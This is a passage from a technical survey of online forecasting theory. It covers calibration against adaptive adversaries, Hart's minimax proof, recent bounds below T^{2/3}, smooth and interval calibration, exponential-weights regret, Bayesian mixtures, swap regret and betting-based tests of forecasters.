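| Forecaster says 0.55 | 6.55 | 5.55 |

An adaptive adversary knows the gaps and that the coin is fair, but it must choose a column without seeing how the coin lands. Both columns average 6.05, so the expected total rises by 0.05 whichever it chooses. If the adversary can see the coin first, it plays 1 against a forecast of 0.45 and 0 against a forecast of 0.55. The total then rises by 0.55, and the adversary can do the same in every later round. Randomising therefore doesn't help the forecaster if the adversary sees the result before choosing.

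Foster turned this idea into an algorithm in 1999, and *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes it. If ones have followed some forecast on the grid at a rate within a small tolerance of its stated probability, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with too many ones and the upper with too few, and randomises between them. Such a pair must exist. With a tolerance of 0.05, the forecast 0.05 can never have too few ones, so if it is outside the tolerance it has too many. Likewise, 0.95 must have too few, so somewhere between them there are two neighbouring forecasts where the records switch from too many ones to too few.

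Randomizing cannot remove the error entirely while the grid stays fixed. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considers an adversary who sees how likely the forecaster is to choose each forecast. The adversary plays 0 if a forecast above 1/2 is more likely than not, and 1 otherwise. If neighbouring forecasts are always at least $\Delta$ apart, the total error on either the high forecasts or the low ones, divided by the number of rounds played, repeatedly reaches about $0.25\Delta$ or more, however long the game lasts. For the ten forecasts above, that is 0.025 per round. A forecaster has to keep refining the grid to drive the average error to zero.

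### Hart's proof of the theorem

Hart found a short proof in 1995, at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem. The proof begins with a much easier game, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy.

A forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy can compute the probability $q_t$ that the next outcome will be 1, given everything that has happened. She rounds $q_t$ to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced values, $1/(2N), 3/(2N), \dots, (2N-1)/(2N)$, and announces the result. Without rounding, if $q_t$ were different in every round, each forecast would form its own group and the errors would never cancel.

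**Two sources of error.** Rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/(2N)$, which adds at most $T/(2N)$ to the calibration error over the game. The rest is chance. In a group of $n$ rounds, the number of ones typically strays from its expected value by at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$. The total over $N$ groups is largest when they all have the same size, $T/N$, and is then $N \cdot \tfrac12\sqrt{T/N} = \tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$. Together,

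$$\mathbb{E}[C_T] \;\le\; \frac{T}{2N} + \frac{\sqrt{NT}}{2}.$$

A finer grid reduces the first term but increases the second, because it spreads the rounds over more groups and leaves less room for chance errors to cancel. The two terms are equal when $N = T^{1/3}$, which gives a bound of $T^{2/3}$. With 1,000 rounds and 10 forecasts, each term is 50, so the calibration error is at most 100, or 0.1 per round. With a million rounds and 100 forecasts, the bound falls to 0.01 per round.

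So far, each adversary has a good reply, but the reply depends on the adversary. The theorem needs one forecaster who does well against all of them. The first claim does not imply the second in general. Hart's example is that every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. Von Neumann's minimax theorem makes the step valid for games in which each player has a finite list of plans and can choose among them at random. The forecasting game meets this condition because it has $T$ rounds, two outcomes and $N$ possible forecasts. So if every randomised adversary has a reply that keeps the expected error to $T^{2/3}$, then a single randomised forecaster keeps it to $T^{2/3}$ against every adversary.

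From this step on, the forecaster needs to randomize. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Either player can win by knowing the other's choice in advance, but no fixed choice wins every time. Similarly, Oakes and Dawid used an adversary to show that no forecaster can stay calibrated on every data sequence without randomizing.

The proof shows that a calibrated forecaster exists, but not how to build one. Solving the game directly would involve a list of plans far too long to search, so practical forecasters use other constructions, such as Foster's.

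### How slowly can the error grow?

For more than two decades, $T^{2/3}$ was the best known guarantee. Hart's near-honest reply cannot improve on it, because an adversary who draws $q_t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 spreads the rounds evenly over the grid and makes the chance error as large as the bound allows. To do better, the forecaster must deliberately announce probabilities slightly different from those she believes. Suppose there have been too many ones after forecasts of 0.60, and the forecaster knows that the probability is now 0.58. If she announces 0.60, she expects to cancel 0.02 of the old error.

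Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, used a board game adapted from earlier work by Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant to find out how far this trick can go. The board is a row of $n$ cells, which stand for ranges of probability. In each round, one player points to an empty cell and the other writes a plus or a minus in it to show the direction in which forecasts in that range will err. The second player may also erase any minus signs to the left and any plus signs to the right. The erased signs represent old errors that the forecaster could cancel by shading her forecast.

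The first player tries to keep as many signs on the board as possible. Dagan and colleagues proved that the second player can limit the number of signs to about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ after $n$ rounds, for some small $\varepsilon > 0$, and that this gives a calibration error of order $T^{2/3 - \varepsilon/18}$. They presented the result at the STOC computer science conference in June 2025.

Dagan and colleagues did not give a value for $\varepsilon$. Like Hart, they used the minimax theorem to prove that their forecaster exists, without giving an efficient way to compute its forecasts. In July 2026, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) supplied an efficient forecaster. It estimates the hidden probability $q_t$, feeds the estimate to the procedure of Dagan and colleagues, and corrects for the errors the estimate introduces. Its running time grows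 roughly as $T^{3.5}$, which is slow for long games but feasible in principle. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294, using a simpler strategy for the second player. Their argument also relies on the minimax theorem, so it establishes a better guarantee without supplying an efficient forecaster.

An adversary can force an error of order $\sqrt{T}$ by flipping a fair coin. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to $T^{0.528}$ in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to $T^{0.54389}$ with an oblivious adversary. The best possible exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663. The recent progress matters more for understanding the problem than for the size of the error. For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the classical upper bound is 10,000, the new one is about 9,500, and the lower bound is about 1,800.

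Shading forecasts no longer helps if calibration is also measured on the rounds in which the forecaster shades them. *Multicalibration* requires a forecaster to be calibrated within several groups of rounds as well as overall. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives a case with three groups in which the error must be at least of order $T^{2/3}$. The forecaster learns the true probability before each round, and the groups contain the rounds in which she forecasts well above it, well below it, and close to it. If she often forecasts far from the true probability, her errors in one of the first two groups accumulate in the same direction. If she mostly forecasts close to it, chance errors accumulate in the third. Existing algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors, so 2/3 is the best possible exponent for multicalibration.

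### Smooth calibration

The Laplace example depends on a distinction that few people would care about. By round 1,000 the rule is alternating between forecasts of 0.5 and about 0.4995, and calibration error treats these as unrelated. Smooth calibration treats nearby forecasts alike. A critic gives each forecast value $p$ a weight $f(p)$ between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. The smooth calibration error is the highest score that any such critic can reach:

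$$\max_f \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t).$$

To score highly against Laplace's rule on the alternating sequence, a critic would need a weight near −1 at a forecast of 0.5 and near +1 just below it, which the restriction on the weights forbids. After 1,000 rounds, no critic can score more than about 2.3, whereas the ordinary calibration error is 501.5. But Laplace's rule is not smoothly calibrated on every sequence. If 500 zeros are followed by 500 ones, its forecasts climb much too slowly in the second half, and a critic who gives every round a weight of 1 scores about 340.

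Foster and Hart proved that some deterministic forecasters achieve smooth calibration on every sequence. Because these forecasters use no randomness, they stay smoothly calibrated even if someone leaks each forecast before the outcome.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) give a particularly simple predictor in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*. Distance to calibration is the total amount by which the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. Up to a constant factor, it also bounds the smooth calibration error from above.

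Their forecaster uses a grid with spacing $1/m$ and keeps a private record alongside its public forecasts. In each round it finds two neighbouring grid points such that, in the private record, the lower has had no fewer ones than it should and the upper no more. It announces either of them. Once the outcome is known, it enters the round in the private record under the lower point if the outcome was 0, and under the upper point if it was 1. Each entry moves a gap back towards zero, overshooting by at most 1, so no gap ever exceeds 1. The private record's calibration error is therefore at most $m + 1$, one for each grid point. The public forecasts differ from the private entries by at most $1/m$ per round, or $T/m$ altogether. With $m = \sqrt{T}$, the distance is at most

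$$\frac{T}{m} + m + 1 = 2\sqrt{T} + 1,$$

which comes to 201 for 10,000 rounds.

In *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, Qiao and Zheng (2024) constructed an adversary that forces an error of order $T^{1/3}$. This was still the best known lower bound in September 2025, when the survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) listed it beside the upper bound of $\sqrt{T}$. Fair coin flips force much less error, even though the number of ones typically differs from $T/2$ by about $\sqrt{T}$. Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster who knows that the flips are fair can keep the distance from calibration to about $(\log T)^{3/2}$. It raises its forecasts slightly after too many ones and lowers them slightly after too few, which cancels the drift while adding very little error.

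Ji and Gu, who developed some of the proof ideas with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, closed the gap in November 2026. Their adaptive adversary keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts. It draws each outcome at random, making the probability of a 1 somewhat above 1/2 when the total is positive and somewhat below when it is negative. If the total reaches $\sqrt{T}/3$ in either direction, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end so that the total can never move back toward zero.

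To reduce a positive total, the forecaster must forecast above the true probability, which is itself above 1/2. Over time her high forecasts turn out too high and her low ones too low, and both errors add to the calibration error measured by a critic whose weights fall steadily as the forecast rises. Whatever the forecaster does, the expected smooth calibration error is at least $9\sqrt{T}/155$. Together with the upper bound, this makes the rate $\sqrt{T}$, although the constants in the two bounds are still far apart.

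Smooth calibration is less useful to someone who acts on a sharp threshold. Suppose a person carries an umbrella only if the forecast is at least 50%. If the forecaster uses Laplace's rule and the weather follows the alternating sequence, the person carries the umbrella on every dry day and leaves it at home on every wet one, while the smooth calibration error stays near 2. Choosing the threshold at random between 45% and 55% each morning would make the person right about half the time, but then the person using the forecast is randomizing instead of the forecaster.

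Ji and Gu argue that smooth calibration captures what matters for people who respond more gradually. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) supports using it instead of perfect calibration in *omniprediction*, where one set of forecasts must serve users with many different loss functions.

### Interval forecasts

Gupta and Ramdas keep the ordinary definition of calibration but let the forecaster announce a narrow interval, such as 45% to 55%, instead of a single probability. The scorer then treats whichever endpoint is closer to the outcome as the forecast for that round, which is 45% if the outcome is 0 and 55% if it is 1.

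In the earlier example, where the gaps at 0.45 and 0.55 added up to 6, announcing this interval reduces the total to 5.55 whatever the outcome. With a coin flip hidden from the adversary, the total could have risen to 6.05 on average, and with a visible one, to 6.55. The forecaster needs no randomness, and the adversary gains nothing from knowing the interval in advance.

With a grid of $m$ forecasts and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1/(2m)$, the average error per round exceeds $\varepsilon$ by at most $m/T$ on every sequence. For ten forecasts and 1,000 rounds, the average error is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. But Gupta and Ramdas prove that when each forecast must be a single number, an adversary can keep the expected excess from shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, even if the forecaster randomises.

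The width of the interval has to be limited, since a forecaster who always announced 0% to 100% would have no error. Gupta and Ramdas compare the two ends to a dealer's prices for buying and selling the same bet, and argue that to most people "30%, give or take a little" is almost as useful as "30%". But the scorer picks which end of the interval to use after seeing the outcome, so the guarantee does not cover someone who has to pick a single number beforehand.

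## What does a regret bound promise, and are Bayesian learners excluded from it?

A regret bound limits how much worse a learner can do than the best fixed choice in hindsight, whatever the data. A no-regret learner can still have a large loss if every available action does badly. Some deterministic learners cannot achieve such a bound, but others can, including many Bayesian ones.

### Choosing from a list

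Suppose a learner must pick one of $K$ actions in each round, and each action has a loss between 0 and 1. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary can compute its next action, give that action a loss of 1 and give every other action a loss of 0. After $T$ rounds the learner's total loss is $T$. It must have picked some action at most $T/K$ times, and always playing that action would have given a total loss of at most $T/K$. Its regret is therefore at least $T - T/K$, which is at least $T/2$. Hartline gives the same argument for payoffs and concludes that a learner facing such an adversary has to randomise.

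The argument depends on the learner having to pick a single action. An investor who splits a dollar between two stocks avoids this problem, because the adversary cannot make her lose the whole dollar unless both stocks lose everything. Randomising gives a learner the same kind of intermediate choice on average.

### Exponential weights

The standard randomised algorithm is exponential weights, also called Hedge, which goes back to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. Let $L_{t-1}(a)$ be the total loss that action $a$ would have had in the rounds before round $t$. The learner draws its next action with probabilities

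$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(b)}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly past losses count. With a very large $\eta$ the learner almost always plays the action with the lowest total loss so far, and with $\eta$ near zero it chooses almost uniformly.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the bound by tracking the total weight $W_t = \sum_a e^{-\eta L_t(a)}$, which starts at $K$. Let $\bar\ell_t$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$. Round $t$ multiplies the total weight by the average of $e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}$ under the learner's own probabilities. Since $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$, and $1 + z \le e^z$ for all $z$,

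$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \;\le\; 1 - \eta\,\bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{2} \;\le\; e^{-\eta \bar\ell_t + \eta^2/2}.$$

Multiplying these ratios together gives an upper limit on $W_T$. There is also a lower limit, because $W_T$ includes the weight of the best action, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that action's total loss. Combining the two limits, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \bar\ell_t - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

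The total weight shrinks quickly if the learner keeps losing, but it never falls below the weight of the best action. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/T}$ makes the two terms of the bound equal, and they sum to $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$.

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.012 and the expected regret is at most 118, or 0.012 per round. Hartline states a slightly looser bound for payoffs between 0 and 1, $2\sqrt{\ln K/T}$ per round, or about 0.017. The number of actions matters little, since going from two to 1,000 raises the first bound only from 118 to 372.

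The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so the bound holds even if an adaptive adversary chooses them knowing the learner's probabilities. Suppose the adversary always gives a loss of 1 to the more probable of the two actions and 0 to the other. The learner's expected loss alternates between 0.5 and about 0.503, for a total of about 5,015, while playing either action in every round would have lost 5,000. Its regret is only about 15, though it lost in about half of the rounds.

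No algorithm can do much better. If a fair coin decides every loss, every learner's expected loss is $T/2$, but the best of the $K$ actions will typically lose less by luck. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the luckier action loses on average about 28 less than the learner's expected 5,000. When $T$ and $K$ are both large, this gap approaches $\sqrt{\tfrac12 T\ln K}$. A more careful analysis of exponential weights proves a regret bound of exactly this form, which is 59 in the example.

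A learner that sees only the loss of the action it played must accept a larger regret bound. EXP3 divides each observed loss by the probability of having played that action, which gives an estimate that is correct on average, and then applies exponential weights to the estimates. Its bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$, which makes it 167 in the example.

### Bayesian mixtures under log loss

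A forecaster that announces a probability is not limited to a short list of actions. Its log loss in each round is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose it is a Bayesian with a set of hypotheses, where hypothesis $h$ has prior weight $w_h$ and gives probability $P_h(y)$ to the whole sequence $y$. Its own probability for the sequence is the weighted average $P(y) = \sum_h w_h P_h(y)$. Its losses over the $T$ rounds add up to $-\ln P(y)$, because the probabilities it gave to the successive outcomes multiply to $P(y)$. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows in an appendix, it follows that for any hypothesis $h$,

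$$\begin{aligned}
-\ln P(y) &= -\ln \sum_{g} w_{g} P_{g}(y) \\
&\le -\ln \bigl( w_h P_h(y) \bigr) \\
&= -\ln P_h(y) + \ln \frac{1}{w_h}.
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The Bayesian therefore loses at most $\ln(1/w_h)$ more than hypothesis $h$ on every sequence, and does so without randomising. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the total regret against the best one is at most about 6.9, regardless of the number of rounds.

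The bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true. The conditionalizer in the ten-round example expects each outcome to repeat the last with probability 0.7, and its log loss on the adversary's alternating sequence is 12.04. Always forecasting 1/2 would have given a loss of 6.93. A learner who divided its prior equally between these two hypotheses would have lost 7.62. Whatever sequence the adversary chose in response to the new forecasts, this learner's loss would exceed that of the better hypothesis by at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

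Bayesian updating is a case of exponential weights. After $t$ rounds, the posterior weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight times $e^{-L_t(h)}$, where $L_t(h)$ is its total log loss. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) presents the Bayesian algorithm in this form, drawing on work by Vovk. The learning rate is 1, which would be far too high for the bound in the two-action game. It works under log loss because each round multiplies the total weight by exactly the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome, so the $\eta^2/2$ term that added up over the rounds in the earlier proof does not appear.

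The guarantee covers only the comparator class, here the individual hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis always assigns probability 0.9 to a 1, the other always assigns it 0.1, and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. Each hypothesis loses about 1.20 per round on average, and so does a Bayesian who starts with equal weights. But a forecaster who kept the weights equal would always forecast 0.5 and lose only 0.69 per round. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) studies learners that must compete with the best fixed mixture in hindsight, a stricter requirement than competing with the best single hypothesis.

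### The regret of Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule is a Bayesian mixture of all possible coin biases. It is badly calibrated on the alternating sequence, but its squared-error regret there is easy to calculate.

The best constant forecast is 1/2, which loses 1/4 in every round. In odd rounds Laplace's rule also forecasts 1/2 and loses the same amount. In round $2m$ it forecasts $m/(2m+1)$ and the outcome is 1, so its loss is

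$$\left(\frac{m+1}{2m+1}\right)^2 = \frac14 + \frac{1}{2(2m+1)} + \frac{1}{4(2m+1)^2}.$$

The regret is the sum of the last two terms over all even rounds. It grows like $\tfrac14\ln T$, reaching 1.6 after 1,000 rounds and 3.3 after a million.

Other sequences cannot make the regret grow much faster. *Online Learning* (2019), an introduction to the field, proves that a forecaster who always announces the average of the past outcomes has squared-error regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$. After the first round, Laplace's forecast in round $t$ differs from that average by at most $1/(t+1)$, which adds at most about $2\ln T$ to the bound. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) shows that no forecaster can guarantee regret of lower order than $\ln T$. The proof generates the outcomes by flipping a coin whose bias is drawn from a beta distribution. The best forecast is then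 the posterior mean, which is Laplace's rule when the beta distribution is uniform.

A forecaster can therefore have small regret and very poor calibration. The result also depends heavily on how one measures regret. The following table shows four ways of scoring the rule's first 1,000 forecasts on the alternating sequence. The third row is for the umbrella carrier with the 50% threshold, who loses 1 for each wrong decision.

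| Loss | Comparison | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Best constant forecast | 1.6 |
| Log loss | Best constant forecast | 3.2 |
| Wrong umbrella decisions | Always or never carrying one | 500 |
| Squared error | Best replacement for each forecast value | 251.6 |

Squared error hardly distinguishes a forecast just below 1/2 from one of 1/2, but the umbrella carrier's decision depends on the difference. *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences* (2013) points out that no deterministic predictor has small regret on every sequence under a loss like the umbrella carrier's. In the last row, the loss is squared error again, but the comparison is more demanding. Replacing every forecast of 1/2 with 0 and every lower forecast with 1 would have removed the whole loss, which no constant forecast can do.

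### When the learning rate has to be lower

Each umbrella decision is a choice between two actions, so the learner needs a low learning rate. If a learner in the 10,000-round game used $\eta = 1$, as in Bayesian updating, the adversary who targets the more probable action could make its expected loss alternate between 0.5 and 0.73. Its regret would be 1,155 instead of 15 and would grow in proportion to $T$.

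Under log loss, exponential weights with a learning rate $\eta$ below 1 raises each likelihood to the power $\eta$ before applying Bayes' rule, which is called a tempered update. Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, note that the learning rate makes exponential weights give the data less weight than a Bayesian would. The statistician Peter Grünwald has recommended tempering for learners whose hypotheses may all be wrong.

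Tempering can make a learner incoherent, depending on what it announces. A learner that states likelihoods and announces its credences in the hypotheses departs from conditionalization when it tempers, so the Lewis–Teller theorem applies. If it announces only forecasts of the next outcome, it remains coherent, as nearly all such forecasters do.

A Bayesian can also have high regret without an adversary, if her model is wrong and the loss is not log loss. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, independently, and she considers only two models, one that always gives rain a 45% chance and one that always gives it 95%. The first has an average log loss of 0.72 per day and the second 1.23, so she soon becomes almost certain of the first. Since 45% is below one half, she leaves her umbrella at home every day and is wrong on 60% of days. Had she followed the second model, she would have carried an umbrella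 every day and been wrong on only 40%, even though its forecasts are much worse by log loss.

Her log-loss guarantee still holds, but her regret in umbrella decisions grows by 0.2 per day. Tempering would only delay this, because the first model would still eventually get most of the weight. She would do better to apply exponential weights to the umbrella losses, which would lead her to follow the second model's advice. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* bounds the loss of Bayesian mixtures under general loss functions, but assumes that the true distribution is one of the hypotheses.

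### Regret under the worst prior

It might seem that Bayesian reasoning has little to offer against an adversary outside log loss, but minimax theorems establish a close connection. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, compare two games. In one, an adversary chooses the worst data for the learner. In the other, the adversary has to draw the whole sequence from a probability distribution that the learner knows, which therefore serves as the learner's prior. They prove that the best achievable regret is the same in both:

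$$\min_{\text{learner}}\;\max_{\text{data}}\; \text{regret} \;=\; \max_{\text{prior}}\;\min_{\text{learner}}\; \text{expected regret}.$$

Their theorem requires the learner's choices to form a compact convex set, such as the ways of dividing a dollar, and the loss to be bounded, continuous and convex in the learner's choice. Convexity is unnecessary if the learner may randomise.

The proof works backwards from the last round. The adversary gains nothing by drawing the final outcome from a distribution instead of choosing it outright, so one can treat its last move as a distribution. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the players can then swap order, with the learner replying to that distribution. Abernethy and colleagues repeat this step for each earlier round. Each round's distribution may depend on what has happened so far, so together the distributions amount to a prior over whole sequences.

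The theorem lets us prove a worst-case guarantee by studying Bayesian learners. *Bandit Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Koren and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this for the ordinary game with $K$ actions. A learner who knows the prior can compute the probability that each action will turn out to be the best, and play each action with that probability. Her expected regret in any round is at most the expected distance these probabilities move after it. The posterior can move only a limited total distance before it settles on an answer, and summing over the rounds gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. This bound holds for every prior, so by the theorem some learner must achieve it against every adversary.

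The proof does not identify that learner. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, used the minimax theorem to show that low-regret learners exist for a wide range of problems, and acknowledged that the adversary's best strategy reveals little about the learner's. Finding the worst prior and responding to it optimally does not necessarily produce a low-regret learner either. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions loses 1. Under this prior every strategy has the same expected loss, so always playing the first action is optimal, but a real adversary could make that action lose every time. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same warning about the best policy for a worst-case prior.

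Terenin and Negrea show how a Bayesian can avoid this problem. Their learner has a prior over the adversary's future moves. In each round it samples the remaining rounds from this prior, adds the results to the actual totals so far, and plays the action with the best total. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which plays each action with the posterior probability that it is the best. They divide the regret into the part the learner expects under its prior and the excess caused by the real adversary behaving differently. With a suitable Gaussian prior, both parts are of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, the best possible rate.

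Bayesian learners are therefore not excluded from low regret, even when they have to choose from a list, unless they choose deterministically. Under a prior like the coin-flip one, a Bayesian considers all the actions equally good, so she expects to lose nothing by randomising between them. But maximising expected payoff gives her no reason to randomise.

### Swap regret

External regret compares the learner with someone who plays the same action throughout. Suppose an investor holds technology stocks for 100 days and bank stocks for 100 days, with the following daily payoffs.

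| | Days in technology | Days in banks |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Banks | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Oil | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The investor earns 120. Holding oil throughout would have earned 100, and holding either of the other two would have earned 80, so her external regret is −20. But if she had bought oil instead of technology each time, and still bought banks on the other days, she would have earned 150, so her swap regret is 30.

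In general, let $\sigma$ be a rule that replaces each action with an action, possibly the same one. Swap regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(a_t, y_t) - \min_{\sigma} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(\sigma(a_t), y_t).$$

Swap regret is at least as large as external regret, because the replacement rule $\sigma$ may replace every action with the same one. In repeated games, small swap regret protects a learner from a kind of manipulation that small external regret allows.

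Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn any algorithm with small external regret into one with small swap regret. The learner runs $K$ copies of, for example, exponential weights, one for each action. The copy for action $a$ is responsible for finding a better replacement whenever the learner plays $a$, and in each round it recommends a probability distribution $q_a$. The learner then chooses probabilities $p$ that satisfy

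$$p(b) = \sum_a p(a)\,q_a(b) \quad\text{for every action } b.$$

Such a $p$ always exists, since it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain with transition probabilities $q_a(b)$. For instance, if the first of two copies recommends playing the two actions with probabilities 90% and 10%, and the second recommends 30% and 70%, the learner plays them with probabilities 75% and 25%. Picking an action from $p$ is equivalent to picking a copy from $p$ and following its recommendation.

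After each round, the learner reports the losses to every copy, scaled down by the probability $p(a)$ of the action that the copy looks after. If each copy has external regret of at most $R$, then for any replacement $\sigma(a)$,

$$\sum_t p_t(a) \sum_b q_{t,a}(b)\,\ell_t(b) \;\le\; \sum_t p_t(a)\,\ell_t(\sigma(a)) + R.$$

When these inequalities are added over all the actions, the left side equals the learner's expected loss, by the choice of $p$, and the right side equals the loss after the swaps plus $KR$. The swap regret is therefore at most $KR$. Hartline notes that a better choice of copies reduces the bound to $2\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$ per round for payoffs between 0 and 1. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.096, compared with 0.030 for external regret.

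### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Calibration offers another way to achieve small swap regret. Suppose a decision maker trusts a forecaster and always picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. Her losses lie between 0 and 1. Consider the $n(p)$ rounds in which the forecast was $p$, of which $m(p)$ had outcome 1. She played the same action $a$ in all of them. Let $d(y) = \ell(a,y) - \ell(\sigma(a),y)$ be what she would have saved by switching to $\sigma(a)$ when the outcome was $y$. Her total saving in these rounds would have been

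$$m(p)\,d(1) + \bigl(n(p)-m(p)\bigr)d(0) = n(p)\bigl[p\,d(1) + (1-p)\,d(0)\bigr] + \bigl(m(p) - p\,n(p)\bigr)\bigl(d(1)-d(0)\bigr).$$

The first term on the right cannot be positive, because $a$ had the lowest expected loss under the forecast. The second is at most $2\,|m(p) - p\,n(p)|$, since $d$ lies between −1 and 1. Adding up over all the forecast values gives

$$\text{swap regret} \;\le\; 2\,C_T,$$

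where $C_T$ is the calibration error. A forecaster whose calibration error grows more slowly than $T$ therefore gives small swap regret to everyone who trusts it, whatever their losses, without knowing what they will use the forecasts for. The umbrella carrier who relied on Laplace's rule shows that the factor of 2 can be necessary. She was wrong on all 1,000 days and would have been right on all of them by doing the opposite. Her swap regret is 1,000, just below the bound of 2 × 501.5 = 1,003.

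In other cases the bound greatly overstates the loss. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, consider a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, when it rains 20% of the time, and a 60% chance on the rest, when it rains 80% of the time. The calibration error is 0.2 per round, but someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead her to the same decisions.

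Hu and Wu therefore propose a measure called calibration decision loss. For a given decision problem, they calculate how much more the decision maker would have earned per round if each forecast had been replaced by the observed frequency of the event after that forecast. The loss is the largest such gain over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is at most twice the calibration error per round and can be as small as the square of that error. It is zero only when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

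They also give an efficient algorithm whose total decision loss grows like $\sqrt T\log T$. This is slower than any forecaster can guarantee for calibration error, which has a lower bound of $T^{0.544}$. The difference is mainly of theoretical interest, because $\sqrt T \ln T$ only falls below $T^{0.544}$ when $T$ exceeds about $10^{46}$, ignoring constant factors.

An earlier measure, U-calibration, uses the largest external regret over all such decision problems, and it can miss errors that matter. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 25% on half the days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always rains. The U-calibration error is zero because no decision maker who trusts these forecasts would have done better with a single fixed action. But suppose carrying an umbrella costs 80 cents and getting wet costs a dollar. At 75%, the decision maker leaves the umbrella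 at home and gets wet every time. With accurate forecasts, she would carry it and save 20 cents on each rainy day.

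## Are regret and calibration also protections against losing bets?

A sceptic who bets against a badly calibrated forecaster at her prices can make money, though not with certainty. Suppose she gives rain a 30% chance on each of 1,000 days, and it rains on 400 of them. The sceptic starts with one dollar and each day spends 3% of his capital on bets that cost 30 cents each and pay a dollar if it rains. His capital grows by 7% on a wet day and shrinks by 3% on a dry day, so he finishes with $1.07^{400} \times 0.97^{600}$ dollars, or about \$6,550. If it had rained on only 300 days, he would have finished with 36 cents.

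Unlike the bookie in a Dutch book, who is sure to win, the sceptic can lose, but never more than the dollar he starts with. A good forecaster prevents him from turning that dollar into a large sum.

### Testing a forecaster by betting

Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, define the game as follows. The sceptic starts with capital $D_0 = 1$. In round $t$ he sees the forecast $p_t$ and buys $s_t$ one-dollar bets on a 1 at that price, or sells them if $s_t$ is negative. After the outcome $y_t$, his capital is

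$$D_t = D_{t-1} + s_t\,(y_t - p_t).$$

He must choose $s_t$ so that his capital cannot fall below zero whatever happens.

If the forecasts are the conditional probabilities of some prior, that prior gives the sceptic at most a $1/C$ chance of ever reaching $C$ dollars, so at most a 1% chance of reaching \$100. Jean Ville proved a converse in 1939, that for any event with prior probability below 1%, some betting strategy takes the sceptic above \$100 whenever the event happens. Any statistical test of the forecasts therefore corresponds to a way of betting against them. Calibration is one such test, and another checks how quickly the frequencies approach the forecasts.

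The sceptic does not need to know in advance which way the forecasts are wrong, because he can put 50 cents into an account that always buys and 50 cents into one that always sells. In the rain example, the selling account loses almost everything, but the buying account still grows to about \$3,280.

He can do much better with help from the Oakes–Dawid adversary, who produces a 1 exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. He buys when the forecast is below 1/2 and sells otherwise, betting enough each time to double his capital if he is right. After ten rounds he has \$1,024.

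### Choosing a price at which the sceptic won't bet

The sceptic's strategy in that example changes abruptly when the price reaches 1/2. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, showed that a forecaster does not need to randomize against a strategy that changes continuously with the price, provided she knows the strategy.

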